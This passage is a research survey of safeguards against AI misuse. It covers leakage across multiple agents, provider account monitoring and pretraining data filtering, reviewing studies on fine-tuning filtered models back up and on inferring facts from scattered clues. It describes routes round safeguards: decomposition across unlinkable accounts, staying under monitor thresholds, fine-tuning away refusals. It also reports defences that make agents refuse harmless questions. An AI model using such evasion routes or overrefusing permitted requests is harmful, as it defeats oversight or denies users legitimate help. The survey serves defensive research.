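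The check is harder when several agents each hold only some of the documents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with invented company records. In one example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has their purchase records, and a third has insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

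Patil and colleagues used 119 scenarios containing both sensitive and harmless conclusions. They gave the questioner a correct plan for reaching each conclusion, so the results show roughly the most that could leak. They compared six defences:

- **Own records:** each agent reasons about a question using only its own data.
- **Sensitive list:** the agent also knows which combinations are sensitive.
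- **List and history:** the agent also sees earlier questions.
- **Estimating knowledge:** the agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and could infer next.
- **Repeated votes:** one agent judges the question several times and refuses if any vote is against answering.
- **Shared votes:** the agents pool their histories of questions and answers, and any one of them can block a reply.

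In each cell, the first figure is the share of sensitive conclusions the questioner failed to reach, and the second is the share of harmless conclusions the questioner reached.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own records | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Sensitive list | 36% / 76% | 34% / 67% | 76% / 64% |
| List and history | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
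| Estimating knowledge | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Repeated votes | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Shared votes | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

The first row overstates the protection that two of the models gave. With Qwen, the questioner failed to reach 31% of the sensitive conclusions and also 31% of the harmless ones. With Gemini, both rates were 34%. The agents apparently did not distinguish between the two kinds of conclusion, and many of the "blocked" cases may have been ordinary mistakes.

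History alone helped GPT-5 considerably but did almost nothing for Qwen, which improved only when the agents also estimated what the questioner knew. That estimate made agents refuse more harmless questions, which lowered Gemini's score by 13 percentage points. Shared votes avoided this loss, but they require the agents to show each other their conversations, which may defeat the purpose of keeping their records separate.

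No method reliably blocked sensitive conclusions while allowing harmless ones. Patil and colleagues also paired each sensitive conclusion with a harmless one and counted how often a defence blocked the first and allowed the second. The best result was 62%, for Gemini with shared votes. These models date from 2025, and GPT-5's results suggest that stronger ones may need less elaborate defences. The shared history will still matter, because an agent can't take another agent's answer into account if it doesn't know about it.

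### What no provider can observe

A bank adds up only the transactions it knows belong to the same person, and it does not see cash paid into another bank. Language-model providers have the same limit. A provider may be unable to connect two accounts, and it has no record of answers from a competitor's model. Nobody else sees what a person reads in a library or asks a model running on their own computer.

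The provider cannot fill these gaps by analyzing its own records better. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that the same log can come from one person combining the answers or from several people who never share them. Verified accounts can reduce the uncertainty, and providers could share records with each other, though this would give more companies access to users' histories. Neither measure covers information from downloaded models or books.

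Monitoring accounts can still be useful. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted partly by banning the accounts involved, although each request could look harmless alone. Opening new accounts also takes effort and can look unusual.

When a provider sets its threshold, it should treat pieces that are already public as known, as Quist expected classifiers to do. If cookbooks cover two of the sauce's four topics, a rival needs the chatbot only for the other two, and a monitor that raises an alarm only when a user asks about all four may never raise one. It makes sense to act on questions about the other two, but about 100,000 of the ten million users would ask about both in a month, compared with 1,000 who would ask about all four.

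## Removing hazardous passages from training data

Anyone who can download a model can run it without the filters its developer applies during use. They can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of texts. To guard against this, a developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns the hazardous material. To protect the sauce recipe, the developer would delete every page that gives it, but the model might still work the recipe out from the cookbooks that remain.

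### Deleting documents or tokens

A document-level filter scores each document and deletes those above a threshold. A token-level filter scores each token and removes only the flagged ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried two versions of the token-level method. Suppose a long travel article names the sauce's secret spice in one sentence:

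| Method | Effect on the article |
|---|---|
| Document-level filtering | The model never reads the article |
| Token-level filtering by loss masking | The model reads the whole article, but training ignores how well it predicts the flagged sentence |
| Token-level filtering by removal | The model reads the article with placeholders where the sentence was |

Models learn even from short passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document-level filter has to delete a lot of harmless text to remove such phrases.

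Both methods are span filters. The token classifier uses the surrounding text, so it can distinguish a computer virus from a biological one, but it does not account for what passages left in different documents reveal together.

### Working out a fact from scattered clues

Researchers began testing this weakness with harmless facts. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one at least 2,000 km away, with some random error in the distances.

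One exact distance from a known city places City 50337 on a circle around that city. A distance from a second known city leaves at most two possible locations, and a distance from a third usually determines which is correct. No single example identifies City 50337, so a filter looking for the statement that it is Paris would find nothing to remove.

The researchers then asked the models which city each code name stood for, without showing them the examples again or letting them write out any reasoning. The models gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. The same study included other tasks of this kind:

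| Training examples | What GPT-3.5 had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distances and directions from a coded city | The city's name | Right 56% of the time |
| Single tosses of a coin | Whether it lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | The models' probabilities showed which coin 22 of 24 had trained on |
| Whether several hidden bits add up to an odd or even number | Each bit | 80% average probability on the right value |
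| Outputs from a mixture of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but above the baseline |

The hidden-bits task is the closest to the treasure cards, because knowing whether a total is odd or even does not reveal any one bit. The model still learned most of the bits from many such totals.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to piece together real hazardous knowledge in this way. They trained their models on thousands of examples about a few facts, whereas the clues in ordinary training data are scattered among irrelevant documents. The city task was also easier than reconstructing a subject that has been deleted from the training data. GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris and only had to match the code name to it, much as an investigator matches a stripped record to a known person. To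 reconstruct the sauce recipe, a model would have to infer something that none of its documents contains.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts a related later finding that some models fine-tuned only to choose risky options could then describe themselves as risk-taking.

Joining two separate facts has proved harder for language models than inferring one fact from many examples. A model that has learned from one document that Marta's teacher is Ruth, and from another that Ruth was born in Bergen, may still be unable to answer where Marta's teacher was born. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed completely at such questions when it had learned invented facts from separate documents and had to answer immediately. It succeeded when the two facts had been in the same document or were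 both in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to join facts barely emerged even in its largest models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens.

These failures offer little protection because current models can write out their reasoning. A model that recalls Ruth's name and writes it down has only one fact left to look up. The models in both studies were also far smaller than today's strongest models.

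### Evidence that filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on areas of biology that could be misused. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version had a classifier review the flagged documents in the final phase, and deleted about 5% of all documents in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

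They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological hazards. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The other had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this second version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense, and school and college biology.

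The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the deleted subjects. The models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, while this attack ran for 10,000 steps.

An adversary could train on more data than this attack did, because its 305 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the models' original training data and training took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, and note that producing the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000.

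Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test had little room to show a benefit.

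Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how well it filters training data. When they added the classifier that did best on artificial test documents as a second check, the filter got worse and the model's hazardous score rose slightly. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as the classifier.

### When the prompt supplies the missing knowledge

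A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, an additional training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

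In a 2025 paper, joint lead author O'Brien and his coauthors argued that a model with a search tool would add little, since a person could read the same pages. O'Brien (2026) no longer finds this convincing, because AI agents help him enormously with his experiments even though he can program. He now thinks the paper made filtering look too good, and that filtering alone cannot make downloadable models safe.

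The test with abstracts was easier than a real search. Each abstract contained the answer in a form meant to be trivial for a non-expert, so the model did not have to find the right papers or combine several of them.

### Token-level filtering and the cost of relearning

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to remove models' knowledge of it while keeping their knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document-level filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

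In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filter, which the factor of 7,000 does not show. They fine-tuned filtered models with up to a billion parameters on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They also tested active suppression, which adds a step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents.

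The table gives results for the largest models. Loss is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer, so a larger increase means more damage.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Increase in loss on medical questions | Increase in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document-level filtering | 100,000 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Token-level filtering | 230,000 | 3.04 | 1.01 |
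| Document-level filtering, then unlearning | 150,000 | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document-level filtering with suppression | 2,090,000 | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Unlearning here means training a finished model to lose knowledge. With suppression, catching up took about 20 times as much training as with document-level filtering alone, but even two million tokens is only about as much text as a few dozen books.

The model in *Deep Ignorance* did not catch up after 305 million tokens. The two results may differ because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style. A model can probably learn those faster than the facts needed to answer hard questions. The studies also used different subjects, filters and model sizes.

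### What a model learns from the remaining data

A model that still knows something about a deleted subject may have learned it from documents the filter missed or from related documents the filter correctly kept. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used chess to distinguish these explanations. They trained models only on games without any checks, and used software to confirm that no position with a king in check remained.

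They then showed the models positions from other games in which a player was in check for the first time. The filtered models gave the move actually played the highest probability of any legal reply in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on unfiltered games. The filtered models had therefore learned how to choose between replies to check without seeing any in training.

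These models had not learned the whole skill. A similar model that had read positions with a check, but was not trained on the replies, gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. Once trained on the replies, models of this kind reached the required level with 3% to 8% of the data needed from scratch, including the data for a short warm-up.

A larger test used Rust, a programming language. Marosi and Antal cut Rust documents to 3% of their usual share in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. At first, 18% of the model's Rust programs compiled, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data. After both models trained further on unfiltered text, the rates were 37% and 41%.

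As models improve, filtering leaves a wider gap in their skills, which is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering affects larger models more. But better models also need less data to close the gap. This is a problem for developers who release their models, because an adversary would need fewer documents to restore the missing skill.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models also lose more from filtering when they are trained on protein sequences instead of text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained without viral proteins. Their performance on other proteins did not suffer.

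The Chinese company Moonshot has tried filtering at a far larger scale. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate doubled, but the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

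This result does not show why so much of the ability remained. The filter may have missed relevant documents, in which case a better classifier would help. Or general programming skill may be enough to find weaknesses in software. In that case, deleting more security documents would not help much, and Moonshot wanted to keep the programming skill.

### Removing a whole subject

If only the pages that give the sauce recipe are deleted, a model might still infer it from the remaining cookbooks. Deleting all writing about cooking removes most of those clues too. It can therefore remove a piece from many of the combinations of passages that would be enough to infer the recipe, without anyone having to list those combinations.

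The chess models provide some evidence for this. Marosi and Antal removed the training signal from related positions, in which nobody was in check but some moves would have exposed the king. This reduced the estimated contribution of the remaining data to the missing skill by 63%. Doing the same to random positions reduced it by 33% in one comparison and 19% in another.

The wider removal makes the model less useful to honest users. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine under both kinds of filtering, and about a seventh under suppression. Chen and colleagues also found that an overly aggressive filter mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology.

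The general tests in *Deep Ignorance* may miss some of the useful knowledge that filtering removes. The biology questions went no further than college level, while the blocklist included terms such as "pathogen", which are also common in ordinary medical research. A vaccine researcher might find the filtered model much less useful even if a student noticed no difference.

Filtering out whole documents can also make it harder to teach a model what to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained on document-filtered data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained on data with individual tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

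A developer that hosts its own models could offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to verified specialists. Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered version first and adding the missing material later, which would avoid training two models from scratch. A developer that releases downloadable models can't restrict access this way, because anyone who has the complete version can share it.

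### Stronger reasoning and search

None of these experiments shows whether a much stronger model could recover knowledge removed from its training data by reasoning at length or searching the web. A reader replying to O'Brien argued that a capable model could derive the missing knowledge from general science, so a developer could prevent this only by damaging the model's general abilities. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could reverse in larger models, which might learn a subject from a few passages the filter missed or from examples found by a search tool.

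A developer could test this safely by removing a programming language from a frontier model's training data and using software to confirm that no examples remained. The model would then attempt tasks in that language under four conditions: answering immediately, reasoning at length, searching the web, and both reasoning and searching. If reasoning alone restored the skill, the remaining training data would contain enough to rebuild it. If the skill returned only when the model could search, the filter would have kept the subject out of the model, but the model could still look it up.

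Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if a model can recover the removed knowledge. A model that has to work out or look up a subject produces more reasoning for a classifier to inspect than one that answers from memory. That helps an operator monitor the model, but nobody inspects the reasoning when someone runs a copy on a private computer.
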